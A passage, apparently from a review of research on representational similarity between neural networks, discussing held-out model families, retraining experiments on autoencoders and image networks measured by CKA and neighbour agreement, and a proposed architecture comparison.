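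A simpler safeguard is to test every prediction on a model family that was excluded from the fitting. Yax and colleagues did this when they used output similarity to predict benchmark scores. Excluding the whole family prevents predictions from relying on a model's close relatives, but it doesn't remove training data shared between families.

Researchers can rerun a network's history with a single change, which they cannot do for a species. *From Plato to Aristotle* includes experiments of this kind. In linear autoencoders (small networks that compress and reconstruct their input) trained without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met a preset standard for agreement in CKA or neighbours, however much data they had. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data. The researchers also trained image networks with two different objectives on 500,000 images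 from one collection. All 64 pairs failed the test for agreement on neighbours, which the researchers had predicted they would pass.

Retraining can also separate factors that are confounded in surveys. Training a Transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text, with several seeds each, would show how much architecture affects the linguistic signatures when release date and data are equal. Fu and colleagues' crossed experiment on number embeddings already has most of this design.
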